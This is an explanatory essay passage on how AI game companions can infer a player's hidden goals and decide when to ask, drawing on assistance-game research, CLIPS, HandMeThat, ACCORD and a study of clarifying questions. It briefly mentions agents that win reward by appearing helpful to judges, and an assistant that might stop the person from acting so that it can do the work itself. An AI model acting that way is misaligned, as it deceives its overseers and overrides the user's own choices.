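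But this arrangement requires the player to notice every change and respond in time. At minute 3 she is underground and can't see the gate. At minute 6 she may have time for only one word, and at minute 9 she would have to break off her duel to keep the companion out of it. Short commands work well when she is watching, has a moment to speak and can correct a mistake with her next order, but she can't reverse a trader's death that way.

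## Inferring what the player wants, and when to ask

A player down a mine can't tell her companion to save her trader, but the companion may have watched her play for hours beforehand. What she gathered, built and left alone is evidence about what she wants. Researchers have made helpers that learn from such evidence, mostly in worlds much simpler than a commercial game, and a few have studied when a helper should stop guessing and ask.

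### A reward that only the person knows

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward. The reward depends on θ, which stands for her goal, such as the house she wants. She knows θ and the assistant doesn't. At each step both receive

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H is her action and a_R is the assistant's. The assistant chooses its actions from what has happened so far, and training looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total over a whole episode.

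An agent trained on a reward model can score well by looking helpful to whoever judges clips of its behavior. Here the score depends on the person's actual goal, θ, whether or not anyone notices. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that this removes the incentive to deceive the person and gives the assistant a reason to find out what that person wants. They keep θ fixed for the whole episode, whereas the person's goal can change in the household model of Puig and colleagues.

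The assistant can estimate θ with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ π_H(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

The human model π_H gives the probability that a person with goal θ would take action aₜ in state sₜ, and the product runs over all her actions so far.

Suppose the companion assigns equal probability to the player building a house or a wall, and the player then places a block at a right angle to the row she has been laying. Someone building a house would do that with probability 0.6, and someone building a wall with probability 0.2. Multiplying each by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.3 for the house and 0.1 for the wall, so the probability of a house is now 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A second move with the same probabilities would raise it to 0.9.

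The product includes only the player's actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* explains that if the assistant also counted its own actions, it might infer from having stood still so far that the player has a goal for which she needs no help, and so continue to stand still.

### Building from a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a Minecraft plot of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, where a person builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the design. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. That is too many to update the probability of each one separately, so a neural network uses the history to predict the block type at each position.

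PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build little or nothing, because most of the blocks an assistant places early in training are wrong and lose points. AssistanceZero, the researchers' method, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating sequences of moves before it makes one. On the building plot, the result of a move depends on what the person will do next and whether a block will be right. Both depend on the hidden design, so the network predicts them, and the assistant uses the predictions to look ahead.

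The researchers first paired each assistant with a simulated builder. Alone, the builder finished 71% of the design and placed or broke 200 blocks. With AssistanceZero, the pair finished 80% and the builder placed or broke 158 blocks. AssistanceZero contributed 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, using a more realistic simulated builder. One imitation assistant predicted the builder's next action and took it when confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other had extra training on recordings of a human expert helping. Each contributed less than 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero contributed 26%. The comparison puts imitation at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had recorded the expert in only nine games. They didn't test full preference training, partly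 because raters would struggle to judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assistance games do better than the usual preference methods.

In the final test, sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-trained imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. On average, they rated the imitation assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them. The paper's main text calls the gap between AssistanceZero and the expert sizeable, which seems fairer than one caption's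 description of AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful.

The participants built from a transparent blueprint that the game laid over the plot, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted and couldn't change their minds. The study also counts it as a success when the person does less, which is a strange measure for play, since a player who loves laying roofs might prefer an assistant that left the roof alone. Laidlaw and colleagues come close to this problem in a footnote on a PPO variant that earned points only for its own blocks. They warn that such an assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

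An assistance game can represent a player who loves building roofs. The reward R depends on the human's action a_H as well as the assistant's action a_R, so the reward parameters θ could award points for the roof only if she lays it. The reward in the Minecraft task counts a correct block equally whoever places it, but the definition of an assistance game doesn't require this.

### Putting words and actions together

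The AssistanceZero assistant and its builder couldn't talk to each other. CLIPS, the system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following*, uses both words and actions. It assumes the person has made a joint plan for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and occasionally mentions some of the plan aloud. For each goal she might have, CLIPS computes such a plan, then multiplies the probability that she would act as she did under that plan by the probability that she would describe it in the words she used. A language model supplies the second probability.

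The main test of CLIPS uses puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. In one puzzle, she asks for a red key but needs two keys to reach her gem. A helper that takes her request literally brings one key, while CLIPS brings both. In a household simulator, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the helper must infer that she wants three of each.

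The table gives the average probability that the system assigned to the person's true goal, over 30 gem puzzles and 25 household problems.

| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

With four gems, a blind guess would score 0.25, so the system could infer very little from the player's movements alone. Once she had spoken, her movements helped the system work out which of several keys or doors she meant. A hundred people each judged 15 of the same puzzles and scored 0.67.

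*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is a benchmark of 10,000 text episodes, each set in a household that typically has over 200 movable objects. A simulated person works towards a goal that the robot isn't told, then stops and asks the robot for something. For example, she takes fruit from the fridge, puts it on the counter and asks for the knife by saying "can you hand me that one on the table please?"

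Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, tried splitting the problem in two. Their system, FISER, first works out which specific task the person is asking for. It then puts that task in place of her ambiguous words and plans how to carry it out. The researchers trained small models of about five million parameters this way, and prompted GPT-4 Turbo to follow the same steps. These are the success rates:

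| What settles the request | People | Small model, straight to action | Small model, task first | GPT-4 Turbo, task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words alone | 100% | 78% | 89% | 80% |
| Her earlier actions | 80% | 55% | 74% | 36% |
| Her choice of words as well | 40% | 36% | 52% | 18% |
| Nothing the robot can observe | 30% | 38% | 43% | 17% |

To illustrate the third row, suppose there are books all over the room and one coat, which is on the sofa next to a book. She could use either, and she says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If she wanted the coat, she could have just asked for it, since there is only one. Mentioning the sofa makes sense if she wants a book, because it specifies which one.

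Working out the task first helped at every level. The small model also beat people in the last two rows, but this result calls for caution because the person in HandMeThat is a program. The model had trained on many of that program's requests and probably learned its habits, which human participants had less chance to do. GPT-4 Turbo made an error that also suggests scores depend partly on knowing the program. It fetched a radish for someone making soup, reasoning that some soups contain radish. The benchmark marked this wrong because its list of goals has no such soup, though a real cook might have wanted the radish.

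More recent language models have done better on the gem puzzles. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) wrote 20 scenarios in the same puzzle world. Eight have clear instructions, six leave out something necessary and six can mean more than one thing. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to 52 human participants, but only when the prompt included seven worked examples of the reasoning. The people had less help, since they received the same information as a simpler prompt with two walkthroughs. Saad and colleagues left out false and irrelevant instructions because they wanted to study cooperative partners. A player who bluffs or jokes with her companion would be a harder case.

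### Players who take the long way

All these ways of reading a person's actions are easiest to apply if she goes about her goal efficiently. The simulated person in HandMeThat follows an optimal plan. CLIPS allows for mistakes by giving each action the probability

P(a) ∝ exp(−β · cost)

where the cost is that of reaching the goal by way of action a. The larger β is, the more reliably she takes the cheapest route.

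Suppose a player leaves her base and can either cross a bridge or climb a cliff. Reaching the mine takes 5 units of effort by the bridge and 9 by the cliff, and the reverse is true for the watchtower. If she climbs, then with β = 1 and even odds beforehand, the companion becomes 98% sure that she is going to the tower. But she may be going to the mine and like climbing. Suits observed that players choose to take on unnecessary obstacles, so this kind of error should be common in games.

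Lowering β makes the companion less confident. At β = 0.25, it would assign the tower a probability of only 73%. But it would still treat a climb by a player bound for the mine as an accident that happens about one time in four, whereas a player who likes climbing will climb the cliff again tomorrow.

Laidlaw and colleagues have the best evidence that the choice of human model matters. They trained assistants with eight models of a human builder and tested each assistant with all eight. Two of the models assumed that people act almost optimally. These two finished nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%, even though the researchers had told them in the solo recordings to build quickly and efficiently. The two models also predicted people's next actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst.

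Defenders of the efficiency assumption can fairly reply that players are often efficient within the rules they have accepted. A golfer won't carry the ball to the hole, but she will choose the club that gets it there in the fewest strokes. An agent whose human model includes the rules of golf can learn a great deal from her choice of club. This works for a duel or a race, where the obstacles are public, but less well when the player has made a private rule, such as not using bridges that day.

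A companion could add private rules to the list of possible goals. The CLIPS paper notes that its method can also represent uncertainty about how much the person wants to avoid each action. In the cliff example, suppose the companion initially assigns a 45% probability to the player heading for the tower, 45% to her heading for the mine by the easiest route, and 10% to her heading for the mine and liking to climb. After she climbs, the probability of the tower rises to 81%, and that of the mine with a liking for climbing rises to 18%. If she then walks past the tower, a liking for climbing becomes the obvious explanation, and the companion can expect her to climb next time. Without that possibility on its list, the companion would have had to treat her route as a mistake.

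But somebody has to add the entry to the list. Players invent goals and handicaps all the time, and a list that covered most of them would contain many that fit any given action equally well.

Another approach is to learn the human model from recordings of people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 games and trained a model to imitate them. It predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. When combined with planning, the model built at about the speed of real people, and assistants trained with this kind of model performed best. A model trained on recorded play could likewise learn that players climb cliffs, without knowing why they do it.

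Predicting what a player will do doesn't establish what would please her. A learned model could correctly predict that a player in free-building mode is about to lay a roof. An assistant rewarded for each correct block could then place the roof before she does, even if she wanted to build it herself.

### The price of a question

Sometimes it is cheaper to ask. Let p be the probability that the companion's best guess is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong guess instead of the right one, and c the cost of interrupting the player. Acting on the guess loses (1 − p) · L on average. Asking loses c, provided that she gives a true answer. The companion should therefore ask if

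(1 − p) · L > c.

Suppose building the wrong thing loses 8 points and asking a question loses 1. After the player's first right-angled block, the probability of a house was 0.75. Starting on a house then would lose 0.25 × 8 = 2 points on average, so the companion should ask. After the second such block, the probability was 0.9 and the expected loss falls to 0.8 points, so the companion should start building. In general, it should ask when the probability of its best guess is below 1 − c/L, where c is the loss from asking and L is the loss from building the wrong thing. Here that threshold is 0.875.

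The companion could also have watched her place one more block before deciding. The probability of a house is 0.75, and her next action is equally likely to raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.6. At 0.9 the companion acts and expects to lose 0.8 points, and at 0.6 it asks and loses 1 point. The average loss is 0.9 points, which is 0.1 less than if it asks at once, so watching is better only if the delay itself loses less than 0.1 points.

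L depends on what the companion is about to do. If the house and the wall need the same trench, the companion loses nothing by digging it and has no reason to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant can dig a foundation with very little knowledge of the design but needs specific information to add decorations. L is much larger for the man at the gate, whom the companion believed with 95% confidence to be a thief. Killing him if he is the trader scores −20 instead of the +2 for treating him correctly, so L is 22. The expected loss from relying on the guess is 5% of 22, or 1.1, so asking a question that deducts one point would still be worthwhile.

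The penalty for asking, c, also changes. It is small while the player sorts her chests and very large in the middle of a duel. If she is out of earshot in the mine, the companion can't ask at all.

One answer may also settle many decisions. If it applies to n similar cases, the companion should ask when n · (1 − p) · L > c. Suppose a wrong guess loses 8 points, asking loses 1, and p is 0.9. The companion shouldn't ask what material the player wants for a single hut, but it should ask what she wants for all her huts if there will be at least two. This assumes that she has an answer and that it stays true, but a player who wanted "something nice by the river" may not have one.

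The helpers described so far don't apply this rule. The CLIPS paper leaves clarifying questions to future work, partly because its method for choosing actions doesn't plan ahead to gain information. AssistanceZero has no way to speak. It does get something like an answer when it places a block and the person breaks it, but this leaves the person to correct its mistakes.

### Looking before asking

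A question is wasted if the companion could have found the answer itself. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ACCORD*, using language-model agents that use apps or do household tasks in text. In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but her shopping cart already contains other things from earlier browsing. The agent orders everything in the cart. It would have seen the other items if it had opened the cart first.

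Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini on household tasks. In eight, the agent acted without information it could have looked up. In 20, it had already seen the information and acted against it. The agent did not need to ask the user in either case.

Their remedy, ACCORD, adds a second agent that reviews any action that would change the environment before the main agent takes it. The second agent searches the record for relevant facts and looks up any that are missing, using only actions that change nothing. It then approves the proposed action or sends it back with the evidence. On the harder of two sets of app tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%.

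The same check would suit a game companion. Before it attacks the man at the gate, it could search the chat for yesterday's invitation and look at what he is carrying. Reading a chat log requires nothing from the player, so c is close to zero and, under the rule, the companion should look even when it is fairly sure. In a fast fight, the delay would matter more.

### Whose silences can the companion fill in?

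Some people leave out only the details their partner can guess, while others leave out details whether or not their partner can guess them. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn to tell them apart. A builder receives instructions such as "Stack three green blocks" followed by "Build a yellow stack to the right". The natural guess is that the yellow stack is also three high. Bila and colleagues note that people made this kind of guess in earlier Minecraft building games and in IGLU, a competition for agents that build from dialogue. In one of those games, a builder told to add another block used the most recent colour, and the person giving the instructions had to correct him.

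The builder in the new study works with two speakers for 20 instructions each. Each speaker omits a colour or a number 12 times. The natural guess about the missing detail is always right for Pragmatic Pia, but right only four times for Literal Lisa. The builder sees the intended structure after every attempt, so it can learn which speaker's omissions it can safely fill in.

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so L is 20. Each question deducts 5 points, and the answer is always correct. By the rule above, the builder should ask whenever its guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. Once it knows the speakers, it should never ask Pia and should always ask Lisa when she leaves something out. Guessing with Lisa loses 3.3 points on average, while asking her and then building correctly gains a net 5.

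The models did nothing of the kind:

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

Gemini questioned Lisa exactly as often as it should have, but it questioned Pia almost as often and wasted nearly 60 points doing so. GPT-5.1 asked the fewest questions, hardly any, even though its confidence ratings in a separate experiment best reflected Lisa's unreliability. In that experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude.

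The human comparison is suggestive but loose, because it comes from an earlier study in which people could type questions but got no reply and lost no points for asking. Half never asked anything. The 40 who did asked on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. These rates don't show whether people would ask efficiently if they lost points for each question, but they do show that people adjusted to the speaker when they had nothing to gain by it.

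The five-point penalty for asking affected the models too. In a pilot without it, they asked about nearly every incomplete instruction. A developer who wants fewer interruptions could therefore raise the penalty, but that alone might produce a companion that never asks and guesses wrong for players like Lisa. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 can also ask when a request is ambiguous, but that doesn't show whether it would learn to ask one player more often than another.

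When the experimenters afterwards asked the models to compare the speakers, the models said Lisa had left out more than Pia, though both had left out the same amount. A companion that made this mistake about two friends on a server might ask one of them for longer instructions, when it actually needed to stop assuming that she meant the same thing as last time.
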